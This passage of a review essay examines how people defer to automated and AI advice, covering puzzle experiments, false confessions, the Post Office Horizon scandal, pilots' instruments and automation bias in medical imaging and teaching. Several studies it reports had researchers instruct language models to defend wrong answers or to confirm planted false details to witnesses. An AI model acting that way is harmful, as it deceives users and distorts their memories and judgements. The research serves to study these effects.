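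Calling someone a liar also differs from choosing an answer to a physics puzzle, because a false accusation can do harm and most people think they know something about honesty. Someone who reads a probability puzzle may have no strong view of the answer. The high rates of agreement in the puzzle experiments therefore don't establish a general rule about how people treat machines.

### From wrong advice to ordinary use

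These experiments include so much wrong advice that they make following a chatbot look worse than it usually is. The first experiment by Shaw and Nave lets us estimate by how much. People got 71.0 per cent of the puzzles right when the chatbot was right, 31.5 per cent when it was wrong and 45.8 per cent without it. If they kept the same habits, the chatbot would improve their accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. If it was right 90 per cent of the time, they would get about 67 per cent of the puzzles right, and more if they consulted it more often.

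These figures show that people can follow most of the wrong advice they get and still be better off, on average, with the adviser than without it. But people who rarely see a chatbot fail may come to check it less, and an average gain would do little for someone who gave up a correct answer on something important.

The instructions to the models also limit what we can conclude. A chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake has not usually been told to defend it at all costs, and it may back down when the user objects. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 sometimes admitted that the participant was right despite its instructions, especially when defending something false. GPT-5, which replaced it in the fourth experiment, never did so in 702 conversations. The results therefore apply most directly to a model that someone has set up to mislead people. The film experiments are closer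 to ordinary error because the model gave wrong answers without being told to, although the researchers chose the questions because the model got them wrong.

Other features of the experiments could have made people more or less careful than usual. Many participants were told not to look anything up, whereas someone with a real medical or legal question can check another source. But Jones and colleagues warned their participants that the adviser might be wrong, and some of those participants learned the right answer within minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot about a career move may wait years to find out whether the advice was good, and may never know what would have happened otherwise.

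The findings about confidence probably generalize better than the rates at which people followed wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants with the chatbot available were about equally confident whether it was right or wrong. The people who answered questions about films were far more confident with bad advice than without it. Someone who feels equally sure after right and wrong answers has no reason to check the wrong ones more carefully, however rare they are.

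## When a record or an accuser contradicts someone's memory

The people who guessed at details in films could have checked their answers by watching the film again, but most of what people remember was never recorded. Someone who thinks she misread a road sign can walk back and look, but if she isn't sure whether she locked a door last Tuesday, she can only try to remember again, using the memory she already doubts. If someone has since told her that the door was open, her second attempt may include what she heard. Self-doubt can therefore go further with memory than with sight, because a record or another person's word may be the only other evidence.

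### Telling where a memory came from

A person who remembers something has to work out whether she saw it, heard about it or imagined it. Psychologists call this *source monitoring*. Memories of real events usually include more detail about the time and place than memories of imagined ones, but relying on this clue can lead to mistakes. After an Israeli plane crashed in Amsterdam, many people said they had seen the crash on television, although nobody had filmed it. They had probably pictured it from descriptions and later mistook that picture for news footage. Pilots have also remembered warnings that never appeared.

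*Memory distrust* is a lack of trust in one's own memory. A mild form is common and does little harm. Gisli Gudjonsson and James MacKeith, who studied real criminal cases, introduced the term *memory distrust syndrome* for a severe form, in which people distrust their memory so deeply that they rely heavily on outside cues and suggestions. Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026), in *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate*, describe two ways that a suspect can get into this state. He may remember nothing about the time of the crime, perhaps because he was drunk. Or he may correctly remember that he didn't do it, but lose trust in that memory during the interrogation.

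A study of 229 Italian adults tested how memory distrust relates to suggestibility. Participants heard a story, retold it and later answered 20 questions, 15 of which suggested things that weren't in the story. The researchers then told participants they had made several mistakes and asked the questions again. Those who thought they were prone to remembering things that never happened accepted more of the false suggestions and included more of them when they retold the story a week later.

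People who distrusted their memories also recalled less of the story, so their distrust was partly accurate. Someone with a poor memory has good reason to rely on other people's, but may also be less able to notice when those memories are wrong.

### Signing, believing and inventing details

*The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* describes three types of false confession that psychologists distinguish. Some innocent people confess without pressure from the police. Others give in to pressure but know they are innocent. In the third type, called *internalized*, the police persuade an innocent suspect that he committed the crime.

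Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, tried to produce the second and third types in a laboratory. Participants did a reaction-time task on a computer at a fast or slow pace. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused them of pressing a key they had been told to avoid. All were innocent and at first denied it. A woman working with the experimenters then said either that she had seen the participant hit the key or that she hadn't.

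The researchers recorded whether participants signed a confession, whether they came to believe they were guilty, and whether they invented details of how it had happened. All three were more common among people who had worked fast and faced a false witness than among people who had worked slowly without one. Signing was the most common outcome, and inventing details was the least common.

Signing is the weakest evidence about memory, because a participant may sign just to end an awkward conversation. Believing the accusation is stronger evidence, but it wasn't necessarily unreasonable. Someone concentrating on a fast task may have no clear memory of where her hand went, and the word of a witness with no obvious reason to lie is decent evidence. Participants who described how they had hit the key went further, because the witness had said only that they hit it and they had to supply the details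 themselves.

Robert Horselenberg and his colleagues later repeated the experiment with participants' own payment at stake, and most people still signed. Critics' stronger objection is that people often press a wrong key by accident, but would know if they had robbed a shop. Melissa Russano and her colleagues therefore accused students of deliberately breaking the rules by helping someone with a problem. Some innocent students still signed, and more did so when the interrogator played down the offence and offered a deal. This shows that pressure can get innocent people to sign, but not that the students came to doubt their memories.

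Another weakness is that participants may see through the trick. In one later version of the crash experiment, 23 participants said afterwards they had thought the computer was rigged. Differences between people, especially in how readily they comply with an interrogator, also explained false confessions much better than the interrogation tactics did. *False Confessions and Influenced Witnesses* (Newring and O'Donohue, 2008) used a computer crash to study an interrogation tactic with undergraduates, who had far less to lose than a suspect in a police station.

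### Fake videos, and memories people no longer believe

A recording is harder to dismiss than a witness, who might have missed what happened. In *Innocent but proven guilty*, Nash and Wade (2009) had people complete a computer gambling task, then falsely accused them of cheating when they came back later the same day. They told everyone that there was a video of the cheating, and showed half of them a doctored one. Those who saw the video were more likely to confess without resistance and to believe that they had cheated.

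People can accept that something happened without remembering it, as they do when their parents tell them about their first birthday. Experimenters who try to plant false childhood memories therefore have to decide whether accepting the event is enough to count as a false memory. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an analysis by Alan Scoboria and colleagues that applied a single standard to 423 people from eight such experiments. About 30 per cent had formed a false memory, and another 23 per cent accepted to some degree that the event had happened. A researcher who counted both groups would report that more than half had false memories.

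Conversely, people can keep a memory but stop believing it. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, a 2025 report, describes Sheri Storm, who remembered horrific childhood abuse after months of therapy. She then found that other patients of the same therapist remembered similar events, and eventually concluded that the abuse had never happened. The other patients' stories suggested that her memories had come from the therapy.

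Andrew Clark, Robert Nash and colleagues produced this separation experimentally in 2012. They used doctored videos to make people remember actions they had never performed, then told them which clips were fake. People's belief that they had performed the actions weakened, but some of the memory remained. Similarly, an optical illusion about the length of lines persists after someone has measured them.

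Neither Storm nor Clark's participants were wrong to stop believing their memories, since the memories were false. But someone could stop believing a true memory in the same way if a person she trusts gives her a convincing explanation of how she might have imagined it. If she still has the memory, she may be able to believe it again when she learns that the explanation was wrong.

### Witnesses who compare notes

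A witness may change her report even when nobody accuses her of anything. Psychologists use the term *memory conformity* for cases where one person's account of an event takes on details from another's. Daniel Wright and his colleagues showed pairs of people photographs of a crime, but only one person in each pair saw a version with an accomplice. When asked alone, 98 per cent correctly reported whether their photographs had included an accomplice. After discussing it, 79 per cent of the pairs agreed on one answer, so one person in each of those pairs had given up a correct memory. The person who gave way was nearly always the less confident one.

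Fiona Gabbert and her colleagues showed people one of two videos of the same event, each including something the other did not. Of those who then discussed the event with a partner, 71 per cent later reported at least one detail they had only heard about. People seem to accept an added detail more readily than a contradiction, probably because they can easily believe they missed something. The first person to mention a detail also tends to stick to it, even when the other person disputes it.

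Much of this deference is sensible. In another experiment, participants were more likely to adopt a partner's version if they believed the partner had looked at the scene for longer, which is a good reason to defer under the switching rule. Confidence is a more doubtful guide, because a confident partner may just be more talkative. People may also go along with a partner to be agreeable, but that can't explain every case, because witnesses have named the wrong source about half the time when experimenters asked where their details came from.

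The bigger problem may be for whoever has to weigh the witnesses' accounts. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, one employee at the shop where Timothy McVeigh had rented his truck said McVeigh had come with another man. Two colleagues first thought McVeigh had been alone, but agreed with the first employee after the three had talked. The FBI believes the second man never existed. An investigator who didn't know about the conversation would have taken the three matching accounts for three separate observations, when they were closer to one.

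### Chatbots that question witnesses

A question can also plant a false detail in someone's memory. Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery, then divided them into four equal groups. The first group answered no questions at this stage. The second answered 25 written questions, five of which assumed something false. For example, one question asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The third group answered the same questions, asked by a supposed police chatbot that followed a fixed script.

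The fourth group also talked to a supposed police chatbot, but a language model commented on their answers. The researchers had instructed the model to confirm the false details. When one participant answered yes to the question about the camera, the model praised her attention and added that the camera had probably filmed the car. Another participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo. The model replied that this did not match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo, and the participant later reported having seen it.

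Everyone then answered questions about the video, and again a week later. The table shows how many of the five false details people in each group accepted on average.

| Questioning | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written questions | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language model that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The language model's effect lasted, but after a week the gap between people it had questioned and people who had not been questioned shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the second group accepted nearly twice as many false details as before. The first test may have suggested some of these details by asking about them.

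The fixed-script chatbot did not differ significantly from the written questions, so talking to a chatbot probably mattered less than the comments did. Nobody in the experiment got the same comments from a human interviewer or in writing, so we can't tell whether a language model is especially good at planting memories or whether any source that claims to have police records would do as well.

It is also unclear how many participants remembered the false details and how many just believed them. The researchers counted any answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale as a false memory. A participant who had no memory of a tattoo but trusted the police records could reasonably have given such an answer.

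Chan and colleagues also report that the language model roughly doubled people's confidence in their false memories, from 0.48 to 1.02 on a scale from 0 to 3. However, this average would rise if more people had false memories, even if nobody felt surer of them. Anyone with a false memory scored at least 1 for it, so an average of 0.48 must include zeros for people who had none.

Other experiments suggest that robots and chatbots can distort people's memories even when people don't think they are talking to the police. In one that Chan and colleagues mention, a social robot gave people wrong information before a memory test, and 77 per cent of the false words turned up as errors in their answers. These participants had only their memories to rely on, whereas the adults who ignored robots in Asch's line task could see the lines. In a 2025 study by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, people who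 read an article and then discussed it with a chatbot that slipped in false details recalled more falsehoods than people who had read a misleading summary. Researchers had set up these systems to mislead people, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

### The Horizon shortfalls

The British Post Office began introducing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. It used its contracts with the postmasters who ran most of these branches to make them pay for missing money. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the former judge Sir Wyn Williams, faults in the software sometimes created shortfalls in branch accounts when no money was missing. Some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew this before the system reached the branches. Postmasters started complaining almost immediately, but for years the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data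 was always accurate.

The inquiry estimates in its first volume that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people based on Horizon data. About 10,000 people are eligible for compensation, many of whom were never prosecuted but paid for losses that didn't exist.

A postmaster whose screen showed a shortfall could reasonably doubt her accuracy without doubting her honesty. She could be quite sure that she hadn't stolen anything, but she couldn't recall every stamp, pension and bill payment that week, so she couldn't rule out having counted some notes twice or typed an extra zero. As in the computer-crash experiment, a slip like that leaves little trace in memory.

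Real mistakes had also happened before Horizon. Parmod Kalia, who became a postmaster in 1990, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2022) that shortfalls of £20 or £30 had occurred when he kept the books by hand. From January 2001, Horizon began to show shortfalls of £100 or £150, which he covered with money from his shop. Someone used to small discrepancies might not suspect the system when larger ones appeared.

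Some former postmasters have said that they blamed themselves at first, and what the Post Office told them made this more likely. Christine Cosgrove said in her statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that she was advised to trust Horizon because the fault must be hers. Many postmasters said the helpline made them feel they were the only ones with a problem. If that had been true, it would have been strong evidence against them. A software fault that affected one branch in a hundred would show up in about 100 branches in a network of 10,000, so a postmaster who was really alone would have good reason to look for the cause in her own branch. The false impression that she was alone hid the best evidence that Horizon was unreliable, which was that other branches had problems too.

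Martin Griffiths ran a Post Office branch in Ellesmere Port, where shortfalls began to mount in about 2009. His family say that the helpline made him feel he was the only one with shortfalls, and he became severely depressed. When his sister told him that other postmasters had complained of unexplained shortfalls too, he would not respond. He took his own life in 2013. The inquiry's account doesn't establish whether he thought the mistakes were his, but it shows that accurate information can arrive too late to help someone who has been isolated for years.

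### Believing the record and giving in to it

Postmasters could pay or plead guilty without coming to believe Horizon, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) gives many other reasons why they did. Those who accepted liability could often get their branches back after a suspension. Brian Skirrow told the inquiry that he felt pressured, and he paid about £15,000 of his own money. A paper by the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board reports that investigators refused to let many postmasters bring a lawyer to interviews. One postmaster described being "bombarded" with questions.

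Someone who was certain of his innocence could still plead guilty because of the risk of prison. Prosecutors often charged people with both theft and false accounting. Williams has little doubt that many defendants' lawyers advised them to admit false accounting, because a theft conviction was likely to mean prison. Sami Sabet, who had a degree in electronics engineering, pleaded guilty to fraud on his lawyers' advice and received a suspended sentence. Harjinder Butoy refused a plea bargain because he believed he had done nothing wrong, and a judge sentenced him to 39 months in prison.

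The case of Siema Kamran and Kamran Ashraf is the clearest example of how little we can learn from a guilty plea. A solicitor advised the couple that one of them should plead guilty. Ashraf insisted on taking the blame, probably in part because his wife was pregnant, and went to prison. Because his plea was a decision about which of them would be punished, it isn't evidence of what either of them remembered.

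Other people may still treat a conviction as proof. Kalia pleaded guilty to theft and was estranged from his son Mahesh for about 17 years. Their relationship began to mend once Mahesh understood that his father's conviction was wrong. A court quashed the conviction in 2021.

Some people's testimony suggests they didn't doubt themselves. Janine Powell turned down the chance to admit false accounting, against her barrister's advice, because she couldn't accept that she had done anything wrong. Christopher Trousdale expected the auditors who visited his branch to find a shortfall and hoped they would "correct the system errors". Jacqueline McDonald's branch made 256 calls to the helpline about transactions and balancing before she was suspended. She first denied every charge, then admitted false accounting and, on her barrister's advice, theft.

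Tracy Felstead's case is harder to interpret. She was 19 when investigators accused her of taking £11,503 from a London branch, and a jury convicted her of theft. In later jobs, she made sure someone else was there whenever she counted the money in a till. She may have lost confidence in her own counting, but she would have had just as much reason to want a witness if she trusted it completely.

### What a case can show that an experiment can't

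Experimenters can accuse people of crashing a computer, but they can't threaten them with prison, take their savings or leave them isolated for four years. Postmasters faced such threats while the same trusted record contradicted them week after week. These cases show that people will accept responsibility for losses that never happened, and they reveal pressures a researcher might not think to include. According to *The Science-Based Pathways*, in-depth analysis of real cases has driven much of the research on false confessions, including the idea of memory distrust syndrome.

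Cases are much weaker evidence of how common self-doubt is. Williams chose 17 to illustrate severe suffering, not to represent every postmaster. He made no findings about exactly what happened in them, and nobody from the Post Office challenged the witnesses' evidence. Most witnesses also gave their evidence after learning that the software was faulty, and were describing how they had felt ten or twenty years earlier. Someone who now knows she was right may remember being more certain than she was at the time.

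In an experiment, the researcher knows what happened and can ask people about it within minutes. Random assignment also shows whether a false witness or a doctored video changed their answers, which no single case can do. Kassin et al. (2025) review police-induced false confessions using several kinds of research and databases of wrongful convictions. For Horizon, the best evidence of what postmasters believed would probably be what they said at the time in letters and helpline calls, before they had heard of one another.

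## Pilots, doctors and other professionals who work with automated advice

Pilots flying in cloud can lose control of the aircraft within minutes if they trust their sense of balance over their instruments, whereas postmasters who trusted their own counts over the Horizon accounting system would often have been right. Most of the automated advice that professionals receive is less dependable than flight instruments, and researchers have found professionals both following it too readily and ignoring it too often.

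### Why a pilot in cloud should distrust her inner ear

Each inner ear contains three looped canals filled with fluid. When a pilot's head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and bends tiny hairs, so she feels the turn. If the turn continues at a steady rate, the fluid catches up within about 20 seconds and the feeling fades. In a well-flown turn, the forces on her body also press her straight into her seat, as in level flight. So if she can't see outside, a steady banked turn feels like flying straight. Pilots call this kind of mistake about an aircraft's position or motion *spatial disorientation*.

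Correcting the turn can make the illusion worse. When the pilot levels the wings, the fluid in her inner ear keeps moving and she feels that she is turning the other way, so she is tempted to roll back into the original turn. A banked aircraft also tends to descend. If she notices she is losing height but feels level, she may pull back on the controls, which tightens the turn and can steepen the descent. In an experiment published in 1954, researchers at the University of Illinois blocked the outside view of 20 pilots with no instrument training, and all 20 lost control after an average of about three minutes.

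The pilot would feel level whether or not the aircraft was banked, so the feeling is almost no evidence that the aircraft is level, and concentrating harder on it won't help. Instructors demonstrate this by asking trainees to close their eyes in flight and say which way they are turning.

Trainee pilots also learn not to rely on a single instrument. The attitude indicator shows directly whether the wings are level and the nose is up or down, but a turn also shows up on the compass and the turn indicator, and a descent on the altimeter. In many older light aircraft, a vacuum pump drives the attitude indicator and electricity drives the turn indicator. Checking one against the other is more useful as a result, because a single failure is unlikely to affect both.

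In December 1999, a Korean Air cargo 747 took off from Stansted at night with a faulty attitude indicator on the captain's side. The captain banked left, but his display didn't show the bank, and he kept rolling the plane. The first officer had a working display, an alarm sounded because the two displays didn't match, and the flight engineer called out a warning. The captain didn't correct the roll, and all four people on board died. He was right to fly by instruments, but the other instruments were strong evidence that his own display was wrong.

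### A fire that pilots remembered seeing signs of

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated cue instead of checking other information. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that aviation researchers described it first. In a 1998 study, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues had professional pilots fly a simulator in which an automated message falsely warned of an engine fire, with no other signs of one. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down, although pilots had said in a questionnaire that the message alone wouldn't be enough to diagnose a fire.

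Shutting down the engine may have been a sensible precaution, since an airliner can fly without one engine and a fire could be disastrous. But about two thirds of the pilots later recalled at least one supporting sign that had not been there. They probably expected a fire to come with other signs and later mistook the expectation for something they had seen, much as people falsely remembered television footage of the Amsterdam plane crash. A pilot with such a memory would sincerely report that she had checked the message against other evidence. The false memories appeared again in a later study with two-person crews, so having a colleague present didn't prevent them.

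Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simpler simulated flight task in 1999. They told the students that the gauges were always right but that an automated aid, which monitored the same gauges, might not be. Students using the aid missed about 41 per cent of the problems it failed to report, while students without it missed about 3 per cent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though they could have seen from the gauges that it was wrong.

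### Trust in the machine compared with trust in yourself

In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray asked people to run a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. The operators could control it by hand or leave it to automatic controllers, and the researchers introduced faults to see how they responded. Operators tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability, and manual control when they had more confidence in themselves. They also tended to stay with whichever they were already using.

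This comparison resembles Maya's switching rule, but an operator compares two feelings, her trust in the machine and her confidence in herself, and either can be wrong. She may reject good advice because she underrates the machine or overrates herself.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) separates two reasons why people give an AI system's predictions too little weight. They may overestimate how good their own information is, or they may treat the system as less accurate than it is, which one of the researchers calls "AI neglect" in an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. In the paper's online fact-checking experiment, people gave the predictions too little weight mostly because they overestimated their own information. Telling people that a system is accurate may do little for those who mainly overrate themselves. Participants also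 put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, so people can check less and still give the prediction too little weight.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale, BI-RADS, which helps doctors decide what to do next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, but which the researchers had prepared. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

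| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA, Dratsch was surprised that wrong suggestions affected even highly experienced radiologists. But the difference between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions helped. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so we don't know how many they would have rated correctly without one.

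If the rates in the table applied to all of the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62 per cent correctly and the very experienced ones about 71 per cent. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent. The inexperienced radiologists therefore followed most of the wrong suggestions but also rejected enough of the right ones to score lower than someone who copied them all.

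The radiologists also had some reason to trust the system. It had made ten correct suggestions in a row, and adding one success and one failure to that record gives an estimated accuracy of about 92 per cent. After that, the system was right only 70 per cent of the time, and nobody told the radiologists that it had got worse.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real mistakes made by commercial software. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, judged them again with the software, which marked suspicious areas and gave each a score. On 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times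 a second compared with 0.47.

When the program wrongly marked something on a normal mammogram, the readers correctly judged 39 per cent of these cases normal, up from 21 per cent when they worked alone. Low scores on the marks may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the study, describes a normal mammogram on which the program's marks scored only 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did with the program.

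However, all the readers worked alone first. They missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms in the second round, but this would also have happened if they had simply become less inclined to call women back by then. The researchers also deliberately included many of the program's mistakes, so the results don't show how the program would affect ordinary screening.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, compares this result with a study published a week later, in which AI help brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Both results can be true, because a program can lead radiologists to miss some of the cancers it misses while helping them find many others.

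### Radiologists who gave the program too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the chance of abnormalities from chest X-rays. For some X-rays, the radiologists also saw an AI program's estimates, the patient's clinical history or both. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the pooled judgement of five chest specialists. By that standard, the program alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists.

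When the radiologists saw the program's estimates, their own moved about 18 per cent closer to the program's but became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent. The program didn't have access to that history, so the radiologists had useful information to add.

On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. The program's estimates helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, but did harm when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

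Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with two mistakes. The radiologists gave the program's estimate too little weight, but that alone wouldn't have made their decisions worse, because moving only part of the way towards the right estimate sometimes leaves a wrong decision in place but never reverses a right one. They also treated the program's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

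Suppose 20 per cent of patients have a condition. A radiologist thinks one patient has a 10 per cent chance of having it, and the program's estimate is 40 per cent. The odds of having the condition are 1 to 4 for patients in general and 2 to 3 by the program's estimate, which is about 2.7 times as high. If the program's estimate is independent evidence, the radiologist should multiply her own odds of 1 to 9 by 2.7, which raises her estimate from 10 to about 23 per cent.

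But the program may have responded to a shadow that she has already examined and judged harmless. Suppose that, among patients she gives a 10 per cent chance of having the condition, the program usually gives about 40 per cent to those without it and about 70 per cent to those with it. A reading of 40 per cent is then evidence against the condition, so she should lower her estimate. Raising it even slightly would move it in the wrong direction. A person can therefore give a program too little weight overall and still be worse off for seeing its output.

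Agarwal and colleagues calculate that hospitals would do best to give most cases either to the AI program alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimates. If radiologists could learn to combine those estimates correctly with their own readings, it would be best to give many more cases to a radiologist with AI help.

### Dermatologists who kept their first answers

Küper and colleagues showed 223 dermatologists 24 photographs of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", saw a supposed AI system's rating and could then change their own. They knew the system was about 80 per cent accurate. Their accuracy was about 64 per cent before they saw its advice and 65 per cent afterwards.

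Dermatologists switched to the right answer only 10.0 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the system was right, and kept their own answer 85.6 per cent of the time when they were right and the system was wrong. The system was right in about 71 per cent of these cases, so the dermatologists would have done much better by accepting its answer more often.

These two scores add up to 0.96, slightly less than the 1 expected of someone who switches at random. So by this measure, the dermatologists were no better than chance at choosing which answers to change. Part of the reason may be the scoring, which counted any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong. If a lesion was malignant, moving a rating from 65 to 58 out of 100 turned a right answer into a wrong one, while a rating moved from 35 to 58 was still counted as wrong. The dermatologists did move their ratings slightly further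 toward correct advice than toward incorrect advice.

Dermatologists who said they trusted the system more were more likely to accept its correct advice but less likely to reject its wrong advice. They therefore deferred more overall but were no better at judging when to defer. The connection was weak. The study's test statistics imply that trust accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation between dermatologists in accepting correct advice and about 4 per cent in rejecting wrong advice. The dermatologists also reported their trust after the task, so some may have trusted the system more because it had persuaded them.

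### When only the label changes

The medical studies used different tools and tasks, so they can't show whether professionals treat advice differently just because it comes from a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list showing which were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. This mark was too harsh for some exercises, which had four right answers and deserved 8, and too lenient for others, which had one and deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a human colleague or an algorithm, and each teacher then gave their own mark.

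| Proposed mark | Average distance from the fair mark: colleague | Average distance from the fair mark: algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an algorithm. After adjustment for differences between teachers, labelling the proposed mark as an algorithm's moved their own marks 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, further from the fair mark. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

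So the label had a small effect, and only in one direction. Teachers' marks were also well over a point away from the fair mark when they thought a colleague had proposed the 5. The proposed mark may have influenced them more than its source did, but the experiment can't confirm this because no group marked the same exercises without a proposed mark.

Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers let the harsh mark stand because they thought the algorithm was competent, and attribute about 73 per cent of the label's effect to perceived ability. This is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings of ability, which were lower for the algorithm than for the colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, although the gap was smaller for harsh marks. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so they may have been justifying their decisions. The experiment shows that the label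 mattered for harsh marks, but it doesn't establish the reason.

Some teachers who seemed to miss the mistake may have noticed it but been reluctant to overrule an algorithm. The list of right and wrong answers made the mistake easy to find, and the researchers accept that the experiment measures deference to a source when the answer is fairly clear. Teachers judging an essay at the end of a long day might defer more, or they might trust their own judgement more because the marking is subjective.

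### Whether expertise protects

In several experiments, experienced professionals resisted bad advice better than beginners did. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. In some scans, an AI system had wrongly marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the system but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

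*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared radiology residents at early and advanced stages of training. Misleading AI risk estimates nearly halved the early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while the advanced residents, who had completed a placement in breast imaging, did about as well as with correct estimates. Some of the early-stage residents' difficulty came from lack of skill, since even with correct estimates they chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44 per cent of malignant cases.

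Yet the experienced screening readers in Britain caught far fewer of the cancers that the program failed to mark. Expertise may help most when a tool gives a specific finding that the expert can check. A specialist can look at a supposed aneurysm and recognise it as normal, or compare a stated risk with the image. If a program marks nothing, she has no specific finding to check and may search less carefully. The students who missed problems that their aid hadn't reported seem to have made a similar mistake.

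Experience can also make people less willing to take any advice. The more experienced dermatologists trusted the system less and followed both its correct and its wrong advice less often. They were no more accurate than their less experienced colleagues, before or after seeing the advice. Among the teachers, the label's effect on harsh marks was clearest for those who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups were too uncertain to show who was most at risk. Hospitals also cannot assume that expertise will stay the same, since one study found that endoscopists detected fewer precancerous growths unaided after they had become used to working with AI.

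### Why some professionals defer too much and others too little

The experiments differed in ways that could have changed both how much participants trusted the tool and how much they trusted themselves.

| Study | When the advice appeared | Evidence of its accuracy | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | With the mammogram | Ten correct suggestions in a row | Followed many wrong suggestions |
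| Agarwal and colleagues | Usually with the X-ray | Performance figures and 50 examples | Gave the program too little weight |
| Küper and colleagues | After a first answer | A stated accuracy of 80% | Rejected most correct advice |
| Goulas and colleagues | With the pupil's work | None | Corrected harsh marks less when they came from an algorithm |

The timing of the advice probably explains part of the difference between the dermatologists and the mammogram readers. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before they saw the system's rating, and changing that answer meant accepting that they had been wrong. Deutsch and Gerard's participants also yielded less after writing down their own answers. A radiologist who sees a suggestion along with a mammogram may start from that suggestion and look for reasons to accept it.

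Seeing an unbroken run of correct suggestions also gives a different impression from being told that a system is 80 per cent accurate. The mammogram readers had no direct sign that their system could fail until it did, while the dermatologists knew from the start that about one recommendation in five would be wrong. Most of the dermatologists should still have deferred more, since they were less accurate than the system. But a professional may hear "80 per cent" and think mainly of the mistakes, especially if she doesn't know that her own accuracy is 64 per cent.

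The radiologists who read chest X-rays had trouble using the program's estimates despite having good information about its accuracy. They had seen its performance figures and practice examples, and only 16 per cent said they thought it was inaccurate. Part of the difficulty was working out how much its estimate added to what they could already see. When a radiologist and the program judge the same image, she can easily count the same evidence twice.

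Researchers also looked for different mistakes. Cases in which every AI suggestion is wrong can show only over-reliance, because there is no good advice to reject. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations about a third of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often they would have rejected correct ones. The inexperienced mammogram readers seem to have made both kinds of mistake, and so did the dermatologists, who rejected most of the system's corrections and still gave up one in seven of the correct answers it contradicted. None of these experiments separated the effects of timing and accuracy information, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

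## Whether people judge worse alone after long use of a tool

The doctors and teachers in these experiments mostly had advice when they decided. Months or years of such advice might also change how well people judge without it. A doctor used to a detection program may search less carefully when it is off, and a student who has always had a chatbot may never learn to solve problems herself.

### Four kinds of decline

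People often call any decline of this sort *deskilling*, but the word can refer to four different changes, and each needs its own evidence.

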